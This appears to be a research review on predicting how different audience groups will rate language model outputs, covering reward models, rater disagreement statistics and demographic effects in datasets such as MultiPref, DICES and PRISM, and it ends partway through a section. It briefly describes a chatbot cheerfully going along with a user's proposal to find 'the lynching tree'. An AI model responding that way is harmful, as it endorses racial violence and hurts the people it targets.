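# Predicting how different audiences will receive language model outputs, and flagging the outputs they will dispute

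## What does it mean to predict that an audience will be satisfied?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Some requests have a right answer, such as a sum, a capital city, or a repair to faulty code. Others are open-ended tasks, which have many acceptable answers. Writing a wedding toast is one, and so is giving advice on whether to leave a job. How good the result is depends on who reads it, so researchers have begun asking models to predict how different audiences will receive a piece of text and to flag text that people will dispute. Much of the best evidence so far comes from ratings of toxic or unsafe text, and less comes from ratings of stories or advice.

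An audience group is a set of people who share a trait, such as faith, age, politics, expertise or taste. Its group satisfaction rate is the share of its members whom an output would satisfy. Suppose someone asks a model for a short note to a colleague whose mother has died, and it writes, "Your mother is with God now, and we are praying for you." If 90 of 100 regular churchgoers would be content to receive this note, and 30 of 100 people with no religion, the group satisfaction rates are 90% and 30%. Pooling everyone gives 60%, which describes neither group. A useful predictor would estimate both group rates closely without anyone having to ask the two hundred people.

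### From many ratings to one score

Two collections of ratings, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, illustrate the usual ways of asking people to judge responses. Both contain requests to chatbots, mostly from real users, each with two candidate responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. In MultiPref, four people compared the two responses, picked one or declared a tie, and marked whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) published the individual ratings behind both collections in *Diverging Preferences*. Until then, the ratings had been available only in merged form. Raters who compare responses don't have to decide what a 4 means, but they may pick the better of two dreadful condolence notes without recording that both are dreadful.

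Nobody can rate every response that a chatbot produces during training, so developers train another model as a substitute. This reward model takes a request and a response and returns a number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard design, a language model with one added layer that turns its internal representation of the finished response into a single score. When the training data are comparisons, the usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the gap between two scores, r_A and r_B, into a probability:

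P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the responses that raters chose usually score higher. With 1–5 ratings, the model can instead learn to predict the rating. Either way, developers then train the chatbot to produce text that scores highly.

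An LLM (large language model) judge is a general-purpose model prompted to grade a response or pick the better of two. It needs no special training. Lambert dates the practice to GPT-4-class models, which gave far more consistent feedback than their predecessors.

Both tools usually give one verdict for everyone, partly for convenience, because a training algorithm needs a number to increase and a ranking needs a winner. But much of the information about individual raters' preferences is lost before the data reaches the model. Teams commonly merge ratings by majority vote, so a pair that split four people three to one looks the same as a unanimous one. Lambert notes that they also tend to reduce graded preferences to "A" or "B", so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. The original public version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement.

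Keeping every vote doesn't fully solve the problem. Consider another invented audience, of sixty non-religious people and forty churchgoers. The non-religious readers give the secular note 4 and the religious one 3. The churchgoers give the secular note 2 and the religious one 5. The religious note has the higher average, 3.8 to 3.2. But if each reader has to choose one note, sixty of the hundred choose the secular one, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices scores it about 0.4 higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, standard preference learning combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the alternatives. With two options this is majority rule, which ignores how strongly each rater feels. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*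 (2026) warns against reading such a score as a neutral "human preference", because it depends on the rule used to combine the preferences.

Researchers who build language software were paying people to label text, and merging their labels into one answer, long before chatbots. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, trace one influential way of combining labels to a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. It assumes that each item has one hidden true label and estimates how often each rater misses it, so it treats disagreement as rater error. Doubts about this assumption grew slowly. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, cites work on annotator disagreement from 2005, a 2015 argument that raters can hold a range of reasonable interpretations, and a 2019 study that found plausible variation in at least a fifth of its data. Plank proposed the term "human label variation"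 because "disagreement" implies that two views cannot both hold, and reserved "error" for things like slips of attention. Since 2021, a recurring competition called Learning With Disagreements has scored systems on how well they reproduce this variation. But Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, found that annotation teams still often rely on agreement as their main sign of quality, although raters can agree perfectly while misreading the instructions in the same way.

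### Four things to predict

Treating disagreement as information does not settle what a system should predict. The narrowest target is one person's judgment. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the 2025 edition of the competition, in which one item asked how sarcastic it is to answer Steve's "hi!" with "hi". Four raters gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a six-point scale. A system with this target receives a rater's identity and must predict that rater's score, such as the second rater's 3. This target suits an assistant with a single user whose past reactions are on record, but it is less useful to someone writing for thousands of strangers.

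For them the natural target is the group satisfaction rate, which this report writes as f(x,g), for output x and group g. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, give the underlying definition. Draw a member h of the group at random, let Y_h(x) be that person's judgment of x on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the average over all such draws:

f(x,g) = E[Y_h(x)], with h drawn from g

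If the judgment is a yes or no, counted as 1 or 0, the average is the share of the group who would say yes. Nobody can poll a whole population, so the true value is itself an estimate. Amin and colleagues asked at least fifty members of a group whether they personally found each online comment toxic. They then asked other people, and several language models, what percentage of the group would find it toxic. This task is perspective-taking, which means estimating how a group would judge something rather than giving one's own judgment. The definition works for satisfaction as well as toxicity.

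An average can hide how a group's ratings are spread, so the aim should be to predict the full distribution. For example, three groups of ten people might rate a condolence message that contains a joke, with a rating of 4 or 5 counting as satisfied.

| Group (invented) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 10% |
| Relatives | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3.0 | 50% |
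| Neighbours | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 50% |

The colleagues and the relatives have the same average, but the colleagues are lukewarm and the relatives are at war. The satisfaction rate separates those two groups and then fails elsewhere: it is 50% for relatives and neighbours alike, although the unsatisfied neighbours merely shrugged and the unsatisfied relatives gave the lowest possible mark. Real ratings can look like this. Another item in the 2025 competition asked how close in meaning "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?", on a scale from −5 to 5. The four answers were −3, −1, 4 and 5. Their average is 1.25, a verdict that none of the four came near. (When people can only answer yes or no, the problem vanishes, because the rate then fixes the whole distribution.)

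The coarsest target is a yes/no flag for contested outputs, those on which people's judgments divide substantially. This may be enough for an editor deciding which drafts to look at again. How many outputs are flagged depends on what counts as "substantially". Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if raters disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs on which nobody felt strongly. A stricter definition, which required at least one rater to significantly prefer each response, cut the share of contested pairs in MultiPref from about 39% to 11%. A flag also doesn't show whether the division is between groups or within one. The religious condolence note produces a between-group split, a difference between the typical judgments of churchgoers and non-religious people. The joke produces a within-group split among the relatives, so knowing that a reader is a relative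 doesn't help predict their reaction.

In principle, if we could accurately predict every individual's reaction, we could work out all the other predictions by counting, and some teams in the 2025 competition built their distributions this way. But correctly predicting a rate of 50% for the relatives doesn't identify the five who will be offended. Amin and colleagues argue that a group's average is also easier to predict than its full spread of opinion. So evidence that a model estimates averages well, which is what their study measures, shouldn't count as evidence that it can imitate individual members.

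### Three kinds of uncertainty

A predictor might return 50% for the relatives because it has good grounds for expecting an even split, or because it has no useful information about them and 50% is its default. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows that researchers have used the same output probabilities sometimes as a model's confidence that it is right and sometimes as the proportion of people who would choose each answer. These two readings require different checks. If the number means confidence, about ninety out of a hundred predictions made at 90% should be correct. If it means human variation, then for each text, the predicted share for each answer should match the share of people who give it.

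Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from missing knowledge, so that more data or a better model could reduce it, and aleatoric when it is inherent in the thing itself. Baan and colleagues recommend representing the two separately. For the relatives, that might mean reporting "50%, probably between 45 and 55" in one case and "50%, but anywhere from 10 to 90" in the other. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) instead trains a model to give the majority label with a confidence score that reflects how far raters disagreed. The score seems a reasonable sign of disagreement, but there is no obvious way for it to also reflect the model's lack of knowledge.

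People are also inconsistent with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 people label the same short texts twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks that included spotting offensive language and judging sentiment. Participants repeated their own label 74.2% of the time, not much more often than any two of them agreed with each other (66.7%). The study was small, and it used fifty texts per task that earlier raters had disagreed about, so the figures probably overstate how inconsistent people are on ordinary material.

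Preferences also shift in settings closer to everyday chatbot use. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later. They favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Consistency also depends on the question, and similarity may be easier to judge consistently than liking. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, and their ratings of repeated pairs never moved by more than one point out of five.

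Some ratings may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses reward models. They report that one person scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They think the rater had no opinion to report, which is plausible for a greeting. When a chatbot answered neutrally about whether Kanye West is a good role model, another person scored the answer 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues think this rater was forming a judgment on the spot, and that the answer seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. They picked these cases because the scores clashed, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

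Inconsistency of this sort is easy to mistake for a divided audience. If fifty people each answer by tossing a coin, about half will say yes, just as if twenty-five were firm supporters and twenty-five firm opponents. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by asking the same people again, which they seldom do. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 language-research papers and found 56 that reported repeat ratings by the same person. They had hoped that repeat ratings would also show why people disagree. Steady raters who differed would point to real differences of perspective, and unsteady ones to ambiguous or difficult text. Their experiment did not support this. Two trained researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but they often disagreed, and their categories did not explain the agreement figures. Ghafouri and colleagues point out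 that steady raters may also be answering different questions. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each may well repeat their own score two weeks later.

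## How often do people disagree about open-ended answers, and why?

Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on about 39% of 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref and 24% of 12,000 in HelpSteer2. These figures count only disagreements in which at least one rater had a significant preference. HelpSteer2's raters didn't state how strongly they preferred a response, so the researchers used the gap between each rater's two scores, treating one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. Under a stricter definition, which requires a significant preference on each side, HelpSteer2 has the higher rate, at 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref.

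Disagreement rates also depend on how many people rate each pair. Suppose 90% of people would prefer response A. Three raters chosen at random will disagree 27% of the time, four will disagree 34% of the time and ten will disagree 65% of the time. Because MultiPref and HelpSteer2 used so few raters per pair, their rates are a poor guide to how often a thousand people would split. The raters were also all fluent in English and were not a cross-section of chatbot users. MultiPref used 189 people from the recruitment site Prolific, and HelpSteer2 used roughly 1,000 US-based workers.

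People sometimes disagree about whether either answer is better, not just about which one. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), people compared 120 pairs of answers written by six models. The researchers dropped one of the six raters, who agreed less with the rest. In 63% of the disagreements among the other five, one rater called a tie and another picked a winner. When two raters both picked a winner, they usually picked the same one. A predictor could therefore be right about which answer people lean towards but misjudge how many of them have a preference.

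Zhang and colleagues also reported Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each pick A half the time, they will agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 75%, kappa is 0.5. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhang and colleagues used a version that squares the gap between two raters' answers. On a five-step scale from "A significantly better" to "B significantly better", the squared gap is 1 for neighbouring answers and 16 for opposite extremes. Kappa is then 1 minus the ratio of the average squared gap to the average expected by chance.

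Kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2, so the average squared gap between two raters was about 73% and 61%, respectively, of what chance would produce. That is weak agreement, but kappa is hard to interpret on its own because it also falls when nearly every item gets the same answer. In an extreme case from *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether a user's stated preference still held in 400 situations, and both said yes every time. Actual agreement and chance agreement were both 100%, so kappa was zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

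### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each collection to find out why raters diverged, and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each collection. The percentages below are shares of diverging pairs, not of all pairs.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecification | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
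| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two styles of hot pot, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, explained with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
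| Refusals | Safety | One response rejects physical discipline for pets and the other lists acceptable forms | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | One response says it can't evaluate a garbled sum and the other has a guess | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Only one response helps to design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Two different ways of pushing back on a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
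| Errors | Hallucinations and other faults | Asked for an algorithm in number theory, one response offers a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Refusals can also get two labels, one for the reason and one for whether both responses refused. Zhang and colleagues concluded that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

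Someone trying to predict an audience's reactions would need to treat these causes differently. Underspecification is mostly a problem with the request. The person who typed the database request presumably had one kind of pretending in mind, and a clarifying question could have shown which. The right length, layout and technical depth depend more on the reader, and a physicist and a teenager may reasonably want different accounts of Schrödinger's cat. Errors may divide readers who notice the mistake from those who don't, or readers who think it ruins the answer from those who think it trivial, and readers' expertise seems to predict these disagreements better than their taste does.

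The mix of causes also depends on what people ask. Safety refusals account for 16% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, probably because MultiPref includes requests from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic built for training harmless assistants. Both collections date from 2024, and newer models make different mistakes and refuse different things, so the rows for mistakes and refusals are likely the most out of date. Long answers, like the 356-word one about necklaces, could still annoy some people.

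I would treat the percentages as rough, since the samples had only 50 to 100 pairs and the larger percentages could easily be off by ten points. The three researchers agreed only moderately on which causes applied (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). A bigger problem is that each cause is the researchers' explanation of someone else's choice. If a bored rater clicked at random on the necklace pair, the disagreement would still seem to be about verbosity, because the responses differ greatly in length. Zhang and colleagues give frequencies only for diverging pairs, so we can't tell whether differences in length are any more common there than in pairs on which raters agreed.

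### Same qualities, different priorities

If style and taste drive much of the disagreement, people should be able to agree on what two responses are like while disagreeing about which is better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven people and 23 pairs of responses, 21 of which had divided a panel of LLM judges. Each person first chose the better response, then said which response had more of each of two or three named qualities, such as conciseness or humour.

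On the 21 contested pairs, two people who both picked a winner picked the same one 57.6% of the time (204 of 354 comparisons), compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed on the separate qualities 92.8% of the time (942 of 1,015). Even people who had chosen opposite winners agreed on 89.9% of the qualities.

In one pair of responses, a shopper had asked which kind of stand mixer to buy. Response A briefly recommended the bowl-lift type as sturdier. Response B recommended the tilting type, with a story about buttercream on the wrist and a comparison to inflexible jobs and relationships. All seven people found A more concise and B more vivid and better at storytelling, but three preferred A, three preferred B and one abstained.

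A simple model shows how this can happen. Each reader has a weight for each quality. The model adds the weight if A has more of the quality, subtracts it if B does, and converts the total into a probability with the same formula that a Bradley–Terry model applies to a gap between scores. The weights here are invented.

| Quality | Which response has more | Hurried reader | Leisurely reader |
|---|---|---|---|
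| Conciseness | A | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Storytelling | B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Vividness | B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Total for A | | 2.0 − 0.4 − 0.6 = +1.0 | 0.6 − 0.7 − 0.9 = −1.0 |
| Chance of choosing A | | 73% | 27% |

Both readers see the same differences but usually choose opposite responses. If A had been shorter and also told the better, more vivid story, the totals would be 3.0 and 2.2, and the readers would choose A 95% and 90% of the time. So two people with different priorities can agree on most pairs and disagree only when each response is better on a different quality. Predicting their choices requires information about both the text and what its readers care about.

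Cao and colleagues fitted weights of this kind to LLM judges, though not to the seven people. They had 21 models compare about 50,000 pairs of responses on 87 qualities. Among the 19 judges whose answers didn't depend too heavily on which response came first, the weights differed between judges, but each judge's weights stayed much the same when fitted to different halves of the data. Even when two of the 21 judges agreed on every quality that both could assess, and there were at least 20 such qualities, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Keeping each judge's assessments of the qualities and relearning only the weights from existing labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.5% to 72.0%.

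The human evidence is much thinner. Seven people and 21 pairs are enough to show that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. The researchers hand-picked pairs with visible differences and chose which qualities to ask about. They also asked for the overall choice first, which may have influenced the later answers. The two mixer responses recommend different mixers, but nobody had to say which advice was sounder, so some of the split may have come from people's views about mixers rather than from conciseness or vividness.

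When two LLM judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. The models' high overall agreement on qualities also depended on keeping only judgments that stayed the same when the responses swapped places. Without that filter, they agreed no more often on qualities than on winners. "Same perception, different priorities" describes the bean recipes better than it describes disputes over whether an answer is correct.

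### How much of it is carelessness?

Some raters clearly weren't paying attention, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 main judgments because of failed attention checks, incomplete responses or other odd behaviour. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found a reply that merely repeated the user's own sentence, which one person scored 91 on one occasion and 50 on another.

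*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that re-reading was more common among raters who agreed with each other, as we would expect if haste causes some disagreement. But going back and forth at least twice between the two responses was more common among raters who disagreed, which suggests they found the choice hard rather than rushed it.

The *JudgeProfile* raters are harder to dismiss as careless, because they agreed on 92.8% of the responses' qualities, which they could not have done without reading them. But nobody asked them to choose again, so we don't know how firm their overall choices were.

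Asking people to explain their choices may not reveal much about why they disagree. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two AI responses, and in 200 trials the researchers swapped the chosen response for the rejected one. Among participants who didn't report the swap, some justified the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had kept some trace of it. Participants' choices matched the existing labels in a widely used Anthropic dataset only 56.1% of the time.

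A more direct test is to have the same people judge the same outputs twice. The closest match to ordinary chatbot use is still the small study of ChatGPT users in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where people gave the same verdict 68% of the time. All the comparisons had started as a definite preference, so a later verdict of "about the same" counted as a change. Strong preferences were more consistent, which suggests that verdicts changed because the choices were close rather than because people clicked at random, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

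If one person's repeated judgments match 68% of the time, inconsistency alone could produce a disagreement rate as high as MultiPref's. Suppose that everyone leans the same way on every pair, but each person picks the other response one time in five. Two judgments by one person will then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and four different people will not all agree on 59% of pairs (1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴), well above the 39% in MultiPref. The comparison is loose, because Zhang and colleagues excluded pairs without a strong preference and many of their pairs were probably easier.

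People can also score inconsistently for reasons other than carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores that the same PRISM raters gave to near-identical exchanges, and found that 136 of 683 pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They also examined 44 cases in which the exchange was exactly the same. Eighteen of these involved matters of opinion, contested values or a request to produce something. The researchers attributed thirteen of the eighteen to people forming a view on the spot, and four to confusion or inattention. For example, someone who asked for a short story about chicken and dumplings received advice on writing a cookbook, and scored it 100 once and 50 another time. But the researchers' coding rules took account of whether a topic gave people a reason to have a view, so the contrast between greetings and serious questions partly results from those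 rules. They also say that inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks.

To see how much disagreement remains after accounting for people's own inconsistency, we need studies that compare people both with themselves and with each other. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled techniques of social influence, then relabelled the same material after a long stretch of similar work. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa), was 0.442 for the same person and 0.319 to 0.327 between people. Subtracting these from 1 gives disagreement as a share of the level expected by chance, which was about 0.56 within a person and 0.68 between people. So people disagreed with themselves about four-fifths as much as with each other. The two-week experiment by Abercrombie and colleagues found nearly the same ratio (25.8% within a person to 33.3%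 between people).

By this estimate, only about a fifth of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. The estimate is crude because practice between the two rounds may have changed people's minds, while remembering an earlier answer would make them look more consistent than they are. Experts in the social-influence study were more consistent than non-experts, both with themselves and with each other, but the ratio was again about four-fifths. Neither experiment used chatbot answers, and tastes in stories or advice may well be more stable than labels for persuasion techniques. If the estimate did apply to chatbot answers, knowing exactly who a reader is would remove only a small part of the uncertainty about their verdict. The average verdict of a large group could still be quite stable, because individual inconsistencies tend to cancel out.

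## Do groups differ, or only individuals?

Two groups can have stable and different average verdicts even when most of the disagreement is among their own members. If we measure the spread of ratings by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, it divides into three parts:

total variance = variance between group averages + variance between members of the same group + variance within one person

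*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) analysed 1,000 ratings of how offensive Reddit comments were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). Men's ratings averaged 1.77 and women's averaged 1.58, and the ratings differed by gender more than chance would easily explain (p ≈ 0.01). The invented ratings below are for a single comment and have the same two averages.

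| Invented ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 60 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 1.77 |
| 100 women | 68 | 14 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 1.58 |

This difference might matter to someone writing for thousands of people, since 25% of the men and 18% of the women gave a 3 or more. It is nearly useless for predicting one reader's rating. The best single guess is 1 for both men and women. If we pick one man and one woman at random, the man gives the higher rating 32% of the time, the woman does 23% of the time, and they tie the other 45%. The gap between the averages accounts for less than 1% of the total variance (0.009 out of about 1.08).

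A single round of ratings can't separate the other 99% of the variance into people's own inconsistency and lasting differences between members of the same group. If the four-fifths ratio from the repeat-rating experiments applied here, inconsistency would account for about 80% of the total variance and lasting differences for 19%.

Small gaps like this are also hard to detect. In a survey of 100 men and 100 women, chance would typically move the gap by about 0.15, which is nearly as large as the gap. With 1,000 of each, chance would move it by about 0.05.

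The real raters differed more by age than by gender, but there were exceptions. Raters under 30 gave a 5 to a comment that called women's studies dumb. Most raters aged 50 or over gave it a 1, though one in their early fifties gave it a 5.

### Do groups prefer different chatbots?

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a project of the recruitment site Prolific that looked for group differences in ordinary chatbot use. The project recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. It sampled 22 groups: three age groups and four ethnic groups in each country, three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two anonymous models side by side. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then did the same for four narrower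 qualities, such as communication style.

A 25-year-old Asian American Democrat belongs to three of these groups, and any of them might explain a preference for one model. To separate the influences, Petrova and colleagues used a hierarchical version of the Bradley–Terry model. Each chatbot has a general skill, θ, and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. For a given person, A's lead over B is

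η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

where u_A is the sum of A's adjustments for that person's age, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one. The chances of A winning, B winning and a tie are then in the ratio e^η : e^−η : ν, where ν is a constant that sets how common ties are. For example, suppose two chatbots are equally skilled and people declare a tie 10% of the time. If someone's groups give A a lead of 0.1, A's chance of winning rises from 45% to about 50%, and B's falls to about 41%.

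A hierarchical model also learns how much groups tend to vary, and pulls its estimates for groups with little data towards the average. It fits all the comparisons together, so if younger people favour a chatbot whatever their politics, the model can attribute that to age.

Rankings varied most with age. On average, a chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older people. Older people also declared more ties (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest group). These models date from 2025, so the ranking itself is now mainly of historical interest.

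The results measure which models people preferred, not how they reacted to single outputs. We can't infer from Magistral's tenth place what share of older British users would be satisfied with a given reply, since many may have liked both of the chatbots they compared. Participants chose their own topics, so older people may have preferred different models partly because they asked about different things. About 72% of the conversations were requests for information and only 10.5% sought personal advice, so the results may not apply to advice or stories.

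Ranks also hide the size of the gaps. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable, so a slight change in preference can move one of them several places. The statistical model also has no term for the individual, so someone who always prefers short answers and someone who chooses at random both make the outcome less predictable. HUMAINE is therefore good evidence that age matters more than ethnicity or politics for these rankings, but we can't tell from it how much any of them matters compared with individual taste.

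The model also assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics simply add up. Petrova and colleagues checked this using tie rates. Among Americans, adding the separate effects of age and politics left only 7% of the differences between subgroups to be explained by combinations of the two. For ethnicity and politics in the UK, the figure was about 50%, although some of those subgroups were tiny (one had 26 observations).

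PRISM, the source of some of the repeated scores in earlier sections, is older but covers more countries. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models in late 2023. Up to four different models replied to each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Some models' ranks changed substantially between regions. Llama 7B fell seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. These are among the largest shifts, so they aren't comparable with HUMAINE's averages.

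Some of this movement was probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 people, the results varied so much that no model stood out clearly among the top ten. Rankings also depended on topic. Zephyr 7B did well in conversations about controversial subjects and less well when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region, so regional differences in ranking could partly reflect differences in topic.

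People's preferences differed even when they asked near-identical questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked some version of "Does God exist?", and theirs was one of many such clusters in which preferences differed. Among Americans, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite out of four, compared with 25% under random choice, so knowing that a user is American would not identify a chatbot that most Americans prefer.

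### When everyone rates the same conversations

A fairer comparison of groups requires people to judge the same text. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) does this for safety. In the main part of the dataset, 123 people in the US each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters from each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. They dropped 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" meant that the rater judged the conversation unsafe. Another part of the dataset has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India.

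In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully said it would wait. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They suggest that the history of racial violence against Black Americans explains the gap. Always guessing "unsafe" would get 25 of these 48 verdicts right, and guessing from the rater's race would get 32 right. Race improves the guesses far more than gender did in the Reddit example, but a third would still be wrong. Homan and colleagues picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is probably not typical.

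In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for such patterns across all 350 conversations. For each group, they divided the members' agreement with each other by their agreement with everyone else, using measures that, like kappa, correct for chance. A ratio above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders. To see what ratios chance could produce, they shuffled the raters' demographic labels many times and recalculated. Age and gender on their own showed no clear pattern, and Latine (Latino or Latina) raters were the only racial or ethnic group with a significant ratio, at 1.14. Grouping raters by both race and gender revealed more patterns.

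| Group | Raters | Agreement within group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men stood out partly because they called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. Asian women agreed with each other less than with everyone else, so "Asian women" would be a poor choice of audience for these conversations. Even the highest agreement within a group, 0.238, is weak.

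The groups are very small, and only the ratio for White men remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Aroyo and colleagues also found that the group that agreed most depended on how they measured agreement. It was Latine raters on a measure that corrected for chance, but White raters on a count of how many people gave the most common answer.

Homan and colleagues analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters. Their statistical model estimated the effects of demographics while accounting for how readily each rater called things unsafe and how readily each conversation was called unsafe. Race and gender again mattered more in combination. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were less likely. Age had a strong effect, unlike in the *GRASP* analysis, but the paper is inconsistent about whether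 older or younger people reported more problems.

Adding demographics and their combinations to the model only slightly reduced the estimated standard deviation of raters' personal tendencies, from about 0.85 to 0.81 on the model's internal scale. This suggests that people with the same demographic profile still differ a lot. However, 44 raters hadn't stated their race, so the two estimates may not cover the same people. By another measure, demographics and the phase of data collection together account for nearly 30% of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with such a small reduction.

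The relevant traits seem to change with the task. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied their method to social media comments that 4,309 people in eight world regions had rated for offensiveness, and found that both region and age mattered. The ratio was 1.31 for North Americans and 1.36 for people in sub-Saharan Africa. A team that ignored age because of the DICES results would have missed differences in these ratings.

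### What does a profile add?

*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether demographics improve predictions of how people rate texts. The researchers combined five collections containing about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 people in the US. The ratings cover the intimacy and sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the safety of DICES conversations. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to predict the rating a particular person gave a particular text.

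One version of the model used only the text. Others also used the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both. The ID number is meaningless in itself, but it links a rater's judgments, so the model could learn that rater 72, say, rarely takes offence.

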